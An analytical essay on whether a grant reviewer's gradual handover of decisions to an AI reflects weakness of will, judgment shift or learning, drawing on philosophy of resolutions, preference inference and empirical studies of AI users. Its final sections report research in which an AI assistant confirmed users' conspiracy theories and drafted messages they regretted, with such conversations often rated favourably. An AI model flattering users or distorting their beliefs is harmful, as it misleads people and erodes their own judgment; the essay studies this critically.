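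On the other hand, all learning changes the learner. A medical student comes to value careful examination partly because of her training, and nobody thinks she should distrust that view because she didn't hold it before. If every change in a person's standards discredited her later approval, nobody could endorse their own education. So the change in Nadia during the year doesn't by itself count against her December verdict.

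It matters whether she would still hold her new view if reading were a real option again. Suppose her funders gave her three more weeks and paid for her to get back into practice. If she then wanted to read the applications, she had probably only been making the best of her situation. If she still preferred the AI, and could point to the 60 grants as her reason, her view would look much more like something she had learned. But she might also turn the offer down because relearning the work would be tedious, which would not be evidence about whether she or the AI chooses better.

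## When is it unreasonable to revise a resolution?

Suppose in every version of the story Nadia resolved in January to read all the applications and had dropped the resolution by December. She might have given way because she was tired, or she might have dropped it because she learned that the AI did better than she did on the 60 old grants. She changed her mind in both cases, so the difference must lie in whether it was reasonable to do so.

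It is hard to say when revising a resolution is unreasonable, because temptation can change what a person thinks best. On a grants evening in June, Nadia sincerely comes to think that approving the AI's list would be best. She seems to go wrong whatever she does. Approving the list would break her resolution, but reading the applications anyway would look akratic, because she would be acting against what she now thinks best.

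We also cannot assume that her new opinion is mistaken. In *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, Rioux (2022) discusses Liam, who has resolved not to drink at a friend's wedding because he is running a marathon two days later. At the wedding, he comes to think that celebrating with his friends is better than he had expected, and he may be right.

### Leaving the question closed

Holton's solution is that Nadia can leave the question closed that evening. Her judgment then never shifts, so she isn't acting against any judgment she holds when she goes on reading. This account is two-tier because it separates whether to reopen a question from what to decide once it is open.

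*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* distinguishes between reconsidering a resolution and rehearsing it. Someone who reconsiders a resolution suspends it and is ready to drop it if the reasons favor doing so. Someone who rehearses it keeps it in force and reminds themselves of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it. Holton compares a resolution to the bolts on a sluice. Inspecting the bolts is safe, but someone who removes them just to feel the force of the water can't hold it back. Nadia rehearses if she thinks "I said I would read these, because the applicants deserve it" and opens the folder. She reconsiders if she asks whether it is worth it tonight and doesn't yet know what she will answer.

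Rehearsal easily slides into reconsideration, but Nadia can't entirely avoid thinking about her resolution. People usually make resolutions against something they would otherwise do automatically, so they have to watch for it. By summer, Nadia reaches for the "approve" button without much thought.

Holton regards willpower as the effort of refusing to reconsider. He argues that people can do this, even though trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it back, because it is much easier to refuse a train of thought than a single idea. Nobody can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but most people can easily avoid working out a long multiplication. Similarly, Nadia can decline to work out an argument for approving the AI's list, even though she can't stop herself from noticing that it is ready.

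Holton supported this account by citing experiments on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. In another, people who had suppressed their reactions to a film let go of a handgrip exerciser sooner. Researchers have since disputed these findings. Holton acknowledged that even if the findings hold, they don't show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration, which was his own conjecture. His claim that it can be reasonable to leave a question closed doesn't depend on that conjecture, because a person can have good reason not to reopen a question however tiring she finds it.

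Holton's pragmatic defence is that people who can stick to their resolutions are better at achieving their long-term goals. Carl Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, describes the useful habit as not reconsidering unless one acquires new and relevant information. This rule is fairly clear in Nadia's case. Her tiredness isn't new information, because she foresaw it in January, but the results on the 60 grants are. Holton adds that the habit has to work without reflection, because if Nadia deliberates about whether to reconsider, she is already reconsidering.

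### Can temptation reopen the question?

Liberman argues that temptation spreads, in a series of steps, from the intention to act to the further intention that Holton relies on to protect it:

1. Tiredness makes it seem to Nadia that she has a reason to approve the list unread.
2. To do that in a way that makes sense to her, she has to intend to do it, so she seems to have a reason to form that intention.
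3. She can't sensibly intend both to read the applications and to leave them unread, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to read.
4. She can't sensibly give it up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
5. She can't sensibly reconsider while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up that intention as well.

Liberman thinks the apparent reason keeps its full strength at every step. Willpower doesn't obviously help. If Nadia can hold an intention against a pull of 10 and tiredness exerts a pull of 20, both intentions fail. She could keep the second only if she had more willpower for it than for the first, and there is no general reason to expect that, since both serve the same goal.

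Liberman suggests that a resolution instead combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often leave a desire unsatisfied without being irrational, so Nadia could reconsider without first giving up the desire. She might also have a separate motive for the desire, such as wanting to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that this desire is just as vulnerable to temptation. Temptation makes some reasons vivid and others faint, so at five o'clock Nadia may care very little about being that kind of person. Bruxvoort adds that such a person wouldn't keep every resolution anyway. For example, an athlete who follows a training plan too rigidly is likely to get injured. She advises developing a character that isn't tempted in the first place.

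These objections concern whether resolutions work, not whether it is reasonable to drop one. If Liberman is right, Nadia's resolution will fail more often than Holton hopes, but each failure could still be unreasonable. Liberman's argument also describes someone trying to make sense of their own actions, but Nadia may often reopen the question just because the list is on her screen.

### Does a resolution count as a reason?

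A more direct explanation of what Nadia does wrong is that resolving to read the applications gave her an extra reason to read them, and she ignores it. The standard objection, which Bratman raised, is that this is bootstrapping. Intending to do something can't by itself create a reason to do it, or people could justify anything just by deciding to do it.

Holton's two-tier account seems open to this objection too. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. It is reasonable for her to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but she has no reason to refuse it if she has resolved to stop next week, so the difference seems to come entirely from her resolution.

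Holton answers that a resolution is a reason not to reopen the question. If someone does reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may not decide the matter. He illustrates this with a perverse god who punishes people for every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would merely be inconvenient. Always deciding in favour of a resolution after reconsidering it is like learning to get the answers wrong, while leaving the question closed is like avoiding the calculation.

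Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that resolutions create reasons in the same way promises do. A promise to collect a friend from the airport lets the friend plan around it, and a resolution lets a person plan around her own later conduct. Nobody thinks that promises involve objectionable bootstrapping, and Sun uses them to explain the awkward cases. A change of circumstances can cancel a resolution, just as a cancelled flight removes the reason to go to the airport. A resolution to do something that one's other reasons clearly oppose creates a reason too weak to matter. Sun accepts that Nadia would be akratic if she kept reading after her judgment had shifted but, like Arpaly, thinks that such akrasia can be more rational than following a mistaken judgment.

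The comparison has a weak point because the friend can release the driver from the promise, whereas Nadia both made her promise and received it. Liberman mentions that some philosophers doubt for this reason that people can make binding promises to themselves. If Nadia can release herself whenever she likes, the promise doesn't bind her on a tired evening, but if she can't, it is unclear how she could ever choose to end it.

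Bales and Handfield (2021) argue in *Resolutions provide reasons* that a resolution provides a reason only if it was rational to form and is still rational to retain. It is hardly ever rational to resolve to stab oneself, so such a resolution usually provides no reason to do it. If someone resolves to take one of two equally good jobs and the other employer then offers more pay, she has new information and should drop the resolution.

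They also argue that a resolution provides a second-order reason, meaning a reason that affects how much other reasons count. For example, if a friend consents to a slightly painful prank, the pain arguably stops counting against it. Similarly, Nadia's resolution would stop her tiredness from counting against reading, rather than add a little weight in favour of reading. This seems closer to what people want from a resolution. It also explains why Nadia can dismiss her tiredness without dismissing evidence about the AI's accuracy. But it relies heavily on the resolution being "rational to retain", and Bales and Handfield doubt that anyone can explain simply when that is. Instead, they offer clear cases. People should reconsider when they get relevant new information, and should usually drop a resolution when they think it has already served its purpose.

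### Looking back without regret

Bratman set out his own, forward-looking test in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), partly in response to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if tonight she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She gets the money for the intention alone, before the time comes to drink. By then, drinking can only make her worse off, so it seems reasonable to drop the intention.

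A good test should let her drop that intention without excusing people who give in to ordinary temptation. Bratman's example of ordinary temptation is Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers to have one beer and read, but after the first beer she briefly prefers a second.

Holton's lecture handout *Strength of Will* (2009) presents Bratman's no-regret condition in two parts. At the end of the plan, the person would be glad if she had kept the resolution, and would regret it if she had broken it. Ann meets both parts, so it is rational for her to stop at one beer. The toxin drinker wouldn't be glad to have drunk the toxin, because she would be ill for no benefit, so she need not drink it. Ginet's explanation of the difference is that Ann can see before dinner that her later change of mind would be a mistake, whereas the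 toxin drinker can see in advance that hers would be correct.

Holton objects with the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. He vows lifelong commitment to whichever of them he is with, and all three lose trust in one another. It would clearly be rational for him to commit to one of them and stick to it. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking either commitment, so he fails the second part of the condition. If he is discontented by nature, he will regret whatever he does, so he fails the first part. Whether he meets the condition therefore depends on his temperament as well as on the merits of his choice.

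In essays such as "Temptation Revisited", Bratman later tied the condition to a theory of which attitudes speak for a person. As Sun explains it, people's general policies have more authority than what they value on a single occasion. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, instead appeals to people's trust in themselves to explain why they should stand by their intentions, and focuses on a kind of regret he calls "trust-regret". Both proposals make regret more than a passing mood, which helps with Yuri's temperament, but they still rely on how things seem to the person later.

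### Distrusting a tired judgment

Nadia might also have reason to doubt her new verdict even if she can find nothing wrong with it. Rioux compares Liam to Julia, who calculates that she owes a friend $60 but knows she has taken a drug that very probably impairs her arithmetic without her noticing. The drug hasn't in fact worked and her answer is right, but she still shouldn't rely on it. Liam likewise knows that keen runners at parties often misjudge how much to drink and regret it later. Rioux concludes that he should return to his earlier judgment. If he can't, staying sober against his present judgment would still be more rational than following it.

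*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* proposes that people attend to disagreement with their own past judgments. Her resolute self's disagreement might defeat the verdict Nadia reaches when tempted. This is persuasive if she can treat her past self as a peer, someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question. In January she was rested and could judge what the applicants deserved at least as well as she can in June. But she hadn't yet seen the AI's work, so she was not a peer about its accuracy. Nadia might therefore defer to her January self about fairness but not about accuracy.

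### The verdicts on Nadia

The table applies these tests to three versions of Nadia, and each entry gives the verdict on her dropping the resolution. In the first, she thinks one tired evening that reading is pointless, but changes her mind by morning. In the second, tiredness and excuses have permanently convinced her that it is pointless. In the third, she has tested the AI on the 60 old grants.

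| Test | Passing shift | Lasting shift | Tested the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holton:** it is unreasonable to reopen the question because of the desire she was guarding against | Unreasonable | Unreasonable to reopen the question; less clear once she has | Reasonable |
| **Bratman:** she should keep the resolution if she would be glad of it later and would regret breaking it | Unreasonable | No objection, because she never regrets it | Reasonable |
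| **Sun:** the resolution gives her a reason, as a promise would | Unreasonable | Unreasonable, unless she can release herself | Reasonable if the results outweigh or cancel that reason |
| **Bales and Handfield:** her tiredness doesn't count while it is rational to retain the resolution | Unreasonable | Unreasonable if tiredness is all that has changed | Reasonable |
| **Past judgment:** she should distrust a verdict that she reaches when her judgment is unreliable | Unreasonable | Unreasonable at first; harder to tell once she agrees with it when rested | Reasonable |

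The tests all give the same answer about the passing shift. They also give the same answer as each other about the tested AI if Nadia mainly wants the money to reach good projects. If she instead thinks that applicants are owed a human reader, she should keep reading according to most of these tests.

These verdicts could matter even for users who never made an explicit resolution. In a review article on Holton's book, Luca Ferrero (2012) argues that people normally expect some desire to conflict with their intentions, so most ordinary intentions are resolutions. If so, the verdicts might apply to a user who simply once intended to keep checking the AI's work.

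### When the change lasts

A slow handover is most likely to produce the lasting shift, the case in which the tests give different results. Bratman's condition handles this case especially badly, because the more completely temptation has changed Nadia's mind, the more easily she passes. In spring, she regrets each skipped application the next morning. By December she regrets none of them, so the condition gives her no reason to keep reading.

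It is also unclear when Nadia should look back. Ann's plan ends at bedtime, but a resolution to read every application has no natural end. The condition counts against Nadia's first few lapses if she looks back after each round, but against none of them if she looks back in December. Appealing to her policies doesn't settle this, since by December approving the list may be her policy.

Her past lapses can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose that on each of six grants evenings up to June she decided that reading was pointless, and on five of the following mornings she disagreed. She would have good evidence that her evening verdicts are unreliable. From July to December she reaches the same verdict every evening and agrees with it every morning. Her evening verdicts now look reliable, but only because her morning verdicts have come to match them. Rioux's argument is about people whose judgment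 returns to normal after the temptation passes, and Nadia's no longer does.

Holton can still say Nadia was wrong to reopen the question in spring. But by December the question is closed again, with the opposite answer, so a habit of leaving questions closed would now protect the handover. His pragmatic defence is also harder to apply. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) objects that such defences need a fixed standard of what counts as doing better. Suppose someone plans to watch one episode in her coffee break. By her ranking at the start, her best strategy is to resist a second episode, but by her ranking after the first, the best strategy allows an exception just this once.

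If someone's old ranking soon returns, that is some evidence that her underlying concerns never changed and that she was briefly confused about what she wanted. In that case, resisting is rational simply because it serves those concerns. Nadia's old ranking doesn't return, so we have to look at her concerns directly. If she still wants applicants to get a fair hearing but has persuaded herself, without checking, that reading doesn't help them, she is failing by a standard she still holds. If she has stopped caring about a fair hearing, the argument gives her no reason to read.

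The earlier resolution should not always take priority. The same paper cites Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her later preference may better express what she cares about.

Andreou also suggests that a broken resolution can still serve as an anchor. Someone who resolves to watch one episode may watch two but stop well short of the whole season. Similarly, Nadia's resolution might keep her reading most of the applications after her first lapse. But that depends on her comparing each month with January, because if she compares it only with the month before, the anchor shifts as she reads less.

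### When the AI gets better

The opposite danger is that Nadia refuses to learn. Suppose the AI's developer releases a much better model in June. On several tired evenings she notices that its choices look sound, and each time she dismisses the thought as an excuse. She is following Holton's advice not to reopen the question when tired, but she may spend months making worse awards than the AI would.

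Allowing Nadia to reconsider whenever she has new information creates a different problem. A smoker seldom learns anything that bears on her resolution, because cigarettes change little from month to month. But AI models change often, so a tired user can find new and relevant information, such as a new release or an impressive result, almost any evening she wants it. Holton's definition excludes beliefs that are merely rationalisations, but Nadia may be unable to tell at the time whether hers is one.

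Nadia could deal with both problems by noting evidence when she sees it and acting on it later. On a grants evening she would write down what the AI got right and carry on reading, then reopen the question on a free morning, when she has no list to approve, and test the new model on old grants. She would then be reconsidering because of the evidence, and she would be in a fit state to weigh it. Sun notes that people often build conditions into their resolutions, and Nadia could have resolved in January to read everything and to review the arrangement each quarter or when the model changes.

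The reviews would have to start early. If Nadia holds the first one in March, she can still judge the applications well and remembers why she wanted to read them. If she waits until December, she will be rested and well informed, but she may be using standards she picked up from a year of approving lists.

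## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the diagnosis

Whether Nadia was unreasonable to drop her resolution depends largely on what changed her mind. Someone trying to find out might start with the charity's software, which logs the applications she opens. The log shows that by December she has stopped opening them. We can infer little from that about why she stopped, as a small model shows.

### One record, three explanations

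Suppose Nadia weighs three things for each application: the harm a bad award would do (v), how likely she thinks the AI is to make a mistake (p), and the effort of reading the application (c). If reading would always catch the mistake, it is worth v × p to her, so she judges it best to read when v × p is greater than c.

What she does also depends on w, the weight that effort has for her at the moment. She reads only when v × p is greater than w × c. If w is 1, she does what she judges best. If w is higher, effort puts her off more than she thinks it should.

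In January v is 100, p is 0.05, c is 4 and w is 1. Any one of three changes would stop her reading:

| Change | v × p | c | w × c | Judges reading best? | Reads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| w rises to 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Yes | No |
| v falls to 70 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | No | No |
| p falls to 0.03 | 3 | 4 | 4 | No | No |

The log is the same whether w rises, v falls or p falls. If w rises, Nadia is akratic. If v falls because she wanted her evenings free and talked herself into caring less about bad awards, her judgment has shifted. If p falls because she tested the AI on old grants, she has learned something.

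The diagnosis depends on both which number changed and what caused the change. Temptation can also lower p, by leading Nadia to make excuses about how well the AI reads budgets. A higher w or a lower v is also weakness of will in Holton's sense only if Nadia made a resolution in January, and we cannot tell from the model or the log whether she did.

A longer record of Nadia's choices may not show which explanation is right. Suppose the cost of a bad award varies between applications. In January she reads whenever that cost is above 80, but by December she reads only when it is above 120. This change would occur if w had risen to 1.5, if she now minded every loss a third less, if her estimate of p had fallen by a third, or if tighter deadlines had raised c to 6. Her choices depend only on how v × p compares with w × c, so all four explanations fit however many applications she handles.

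Several small changes could also combine. If w rises to 1.1, v falls to 95 and p falls to 0.046, then v × p is 4.37 and w × c is 4.4, so she stops reading. None of these changes alone would have stopped her. She is akratic, because v × p is still more than c, which is 4, but akrasia is only part of the explanation. A handover that took a year could easily have such mixed causes.

Watching Nadia when she isn't tempted, perhaps on a free morning, would help. If she reads then, a higher w in the evenings would explain the difference. But the observer has to assume that a free morning reduces the temptation without also making the reading easier, and can't check that from the log.

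### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. Researchers usually assume that the person picks the best option, apart from random slips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys results of this kind, including a proof that watching such a person in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

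Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. A reward function scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which includes all her biases and lapses, turns those wants into conduct. Together these produce her policy, the complete rule for what she would do in every situation. They assume an observer who already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to her actions, and who only has to separate the planner from the reward function.

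"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that every reward function fits every policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy anyway. Without some restriction on planners, even complete knowledge of what Nadia would do puts no limit on what she might want.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applied to Nadia, their result puts these among the simplest:

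- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the option she wants least.

These explanations are absurd, but their programs are short. Any explanation that fits produces the policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is close to that minimum. Sensible explanations also have opposites that are about as simple. If Nadia wants good awards but sometimes tires, her conduct would be the same if both her wants and the way she pursues them were reversed, so that she wanted bad awards and pursued them backwards.

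These results hold for any programming language in which the extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that taking a program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

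The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use to predict. But someone trying to help Nadia would act differently depending on which account of her wants they accepted, so it matters which account is right.

People judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about wants and rationality that don't come from observation alone. These assumptions rule out the possibility that Nadia wants bad awards. They don't settle whether w rose, v fell or p fell, because all three are ordinary changes.

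### Assuming a particular bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what an observer can infer by assuming a particular form of irrationality. Their program calculates which combinations of preferences, beliefs and hyperbolic discounting best explain a series of choices, allowing that the beliefs may be false. In one example, a fictional walker eats at a doughnut shop twice, and once takes a detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop and eats at a vegetarian café. A program that leaves out temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Theirs gives a 59 percent probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the same episodes agreed.

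This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Evans and colleagues supply the kind of assumption it shows is necessary. They also acknowledge that a few choices often fit several explanations. When they didn't tell people what a walker knew or liked, false beliefs and different tastes were more popular explanations than temptation. The program treats a person's wants as fixed, so it could represent a temptation that returns every grants evening, but not one that had permanently lowered v. Because the walkers are invented, Evans and colleagues could compare the program's answers only with other people's guesses.

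In more recent work, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who overlooked certain hazards, and estimated the strength of these biases from their driving. They also tried to explain a driver who overlooked ice as one who got some reward from driving on it, but this explanation fitted worse. So behaviour can rule out some mistaken explanations once the observer has narrowed the options. But Banerjee and colleagues took the drivers' goals as known, whereas an observer of Nadia doesn't know whether v has changed.

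Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning what is best for them. If someone's choices improve until they are, on average, almost as good as the best option, an observer can do well by assuming that her latest choice was best. The observer still can't tell how much better it was than the alternatives. In Nadia's case, this rule would favour approving lists unread, since that is what she did last. That conclusion would be right if she had been learning, but it isn't evidence that she was.

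Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. An observer who assumed this would set Nadia's p to the AI's true error rate, and would misjudge what she wants if she was wrong about that rate. When observers already know what people want, they can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite research that inferred what professional tennis players believed about where to serve, since we can safely assume they want to win the game. Observers can also misjudge what someone wants by overlooking constraints. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that a model leaves out. Someone who didn't know about the funders' deadlines might conclude that Nadia had stopped caring about bad awards.

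### Plans she doesn't keep

Suppose Nadia books time in her calendar to read before every round, but then usually approves the list unread. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that this pattern need not be due to temptation, even though it looks that way. In one experiment they discuss, about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20 percent still chose it on the day.

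People can choose a healthy snack more often in advance than on the day without being inconsistent. Suppose that on the day each person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 point, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5 points. People who don't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about 50 percent choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 percent on the day.

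Nadia may similarly book the time in case a round includes applications that need her. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, when someone chooses between two options, changes of plan rule out consistent preferences only if the person reverses the plan every time. If Nadia kept even one plan in ten, her record would not prove that her preferences were inconsistent.

They suggest measuring the strength of preferences in money. Over many rounds, an observer could ask Nadia, both in advance and on the evening itself, how much of a payment due next year she would give up to have the applications read. A lower average answer on the evenings would be evidence of inconsistency, provided next year's money was worth the same to her each time.

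### Four tests and how they can mislead

An observer can learn more by questioning Nadia and changing her circumstances. Each diagnosis predicts a different pattern of results:

| Test | Akrasia | Judgment shift | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her what would be best as she approves the list | Reading | Approving, because reading achieves little | Approving, because the AI did well when she checked |
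| On a quiet morning, offer to lock the AI's ranking until she has read the applications | She accepts | She accepts if the shift has passed, and declines if it has lasted | She declines |
| Show her that the AI's true error rate is 5 percent | She still thinks she should read, and doesn't | She still approves the list without misgivings | She starts reading again |
| Ask her what is best after a month without the AI | Reading, as she thought before | Reading again, if temptation was sustaining her new view | Approving, for the same reasons as before |

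Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to these tests, because a policy includes everything Nadia would say or agree to. The tests therefore require modest assumptions, such as that she usually means what she says, each of which can be false.

Asking Nadia as she acts is the most direct way to detect akrasia. But she may say "I should be reading" because it is the charity's policy, or because the question has just made her think of it. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values vary with the order of questions. Asking is less useful for separating a judgment shift from learning, since either can leave her sincerely favouring the AI. The date of her evidence may help show which occurred. If she tested the AI only after she had stopped reading, the test can't be why she stopped, although it may be a good reason not to start again.

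Accepting the lock would suggest that Nadia expects to be tempted and wants to resist. But Strack and Taubinsky note that people who would benefit from a commitment may refuse it because they want flexibility, and that others accept one more or less by accident. Suppose that in the model w is 1.5, so Nadia never reads without the lock. On four evenings in five, the lock would gain her 1 point per application by making her read. On the fifth, her child is ill, c is 12, and reading would leave her 7 points worse off. On average, the lock would leave her 0.6 points worse off, so she should decline it even though she is akratic on the other four evenings. She might also decline because she wrongly expects to resist temptation without help.

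Showing Nadia the error rate helps with the diagnosis only if the rate falls in a narrow range. Suppose she believes whatever figure she sees. If she had learned that p was 0.03, she will start reading again at any rate above 4 percent. If v had fallen to 70, she will start again above about 5.7 percent, and if w had risen to 1.5, above 6 percent. At 5 percent, then, she starts again only if she had learned, while at 8 percent she does so in all three cases. The test can also mistake a judgment shift for learning. If temptation had lowered p instead of v, the correct figure might bring her back to reading just as quickly. And someone who had learned from good evidence might reasonably reject the figure if it came from an older model.

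A month without the AI removes the daily temptation, but it also changes what Nadia knows. She may recover her skill, notice mistakes the AI would have made, and conclude for good new reasons that she should read. Or temptation may have changed her judgment in spring, and the new judgment may now be so settled that a month makes no difference. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments to distinguish people whose choices depend on how soon a reward arrives from people whose preferences change between one date and another. To make a similar comparison, an observer would ask Nadia, before and after the month, whether she favours reading for the coming round and for a distant one. If both times she favours it for the distant round but not the coming one, a recurring temptation is the likelier explanation. If her answers about both rounds have changed together, the observer still needs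 to ask what she noticed during the month.

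## What studies of AI users show

Researchers mostly study how much people rely on AI and whether it benefits them. They rarely ask users what they think would be best when they hand over a decision, although akrasia can't be diagnosed without knowing this. Their results still make some explanations of a handover more likely than others.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published in January 2026, analyses 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working for Anthropic at the time. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript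 seldom reveals what someone really values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms her suspicion that colleagues are spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user asks the assistant to make moral judgments for her, such as whether she is a good person.
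- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant, such as what to write to a partner.

A small AI model first filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. The resulting rates are approximate. Over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" and "moderate" count as agreeing. The filter kept almost 90 percent of the conversations it should have kept.

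The rates are also low. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two severe forms were rarer but still above 0.01 percent. The model detected signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations (95 percent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052) and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent (0.016 to 0.021), or about 270 conversations in the sample. It detected no actual distortion of value judgments. Low rates can still affect many people, since 0.076 percent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

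Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those about healthcare and wellness or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 percent. Rates also tended to be higher when users seemed vulnerable, seemed dependent on or attached to the assistant, or treated it as an authority.

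We can learn little about gradual handovers from these figures, because the researchers rated each conversation separately. Nadia's assistant might have received a "mild" rating in March and a "moderate" one in December, and nobody would have connected the two. Within conversations, the researchers found that users who delegated actions mostly came back for instructions at each new decision without handing over increasingly important ones, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate.

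### Regret, relapse and continued belief

The users whose actions were distorted had typically sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". This regret shows that they judged the message a mistake afterwards, but akrasia requires that they already thought so when they sent it. Someone who thinks a message is perfect when she sends it, then regrets it because of an angry reply, has changed her mind.

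Another remark, "I should have listened to my own intuition", comes closer to akrasia because it suggests that the user had doubts when she sent the message. But having doubts falls short of concluding that it would be better overall not to send it, and people may remember their doubts more clearly after things go wrong.

The best candidates for akrasia or a broken resolution are among the users who relied on the assistant most heavily. A summary of one group of them mentions "compulsive returning despite stated intentions to act independently". If these users had formed their intentions to resist an urge they expected, they broke resolutions. If they still thought, as they typed the next question, that they should decide for themselves, they were also akratic. We can't tell whether either was the case, because the summary was written by an AI model to describe many conversations together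 and doesn't include how many users returned in this way or what they were thinking. Some of the same group asked whether to shower or eat first, so they may have been too unwell to choose freely.

Reddit users describe the struggle in more detail. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), one user reports being unable to stop "[d]espite trying to quit ChatGPT by deleting my account and chats repeatedly". *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who deleted a companion app in moments of clarity and went back to it when they felt low. One wrote, "I always end up reinstalling it whenever I'm feeling low". Deleting an app is a fairly clear sign of a resolution, and giving in to the urge that the deletion was meant to resist looks like weakness of will in Holton's sense. It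 is less clear whether these teenagers reinstalled the app against their judgment or whether their judgment changed for an evening and then changed back.

They may also have been compelled, but some evidence suggests that many such users could resist. In posts by people who used chatbots for escapist role-play, 18 of the 19 that mentioned substitutes, such as writing stories or drawing, called them helpful. On Mele's account, a desire that a hobby can counter is probably not irresistible. But people who post about quitting are not typical users, and most of them wanted company or escape rather than a chatbot to make their decisions.

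People whose beliefs the AI had distorted usually showed no regret. They adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. They were acting on their own judgment, so they were not akratic. Whether their judgment had shifted in Holton's sense depends on why they believed the theories. Users typically sought confirmation, received it and built on it, which suggests that they wanted the theory to be true. But a confident-sounding source can also mislead a person who feels no temptation.

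The researchers found no distorted value judgments in the main sample, but this is weak evidence that such judgments are rare. The researchers could detect one only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, and a person whose judgment has permanently shifted would not see the change as harm.

### Approval and flattery

Sharma and his co-authors also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about basic errors may also have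 made up less of the sample as Claude made fewer of them. The data don't track individual users over time, so they can't show that anyone handed over more decisions.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with each kind of disempowerment potential, and to those in which the AI had actually distorted their beliefs. They did so less often than average when the AI had distorted their actions or value judgments. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because the model often identified these cases by the user's regret. Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations included some distorted value judgments.

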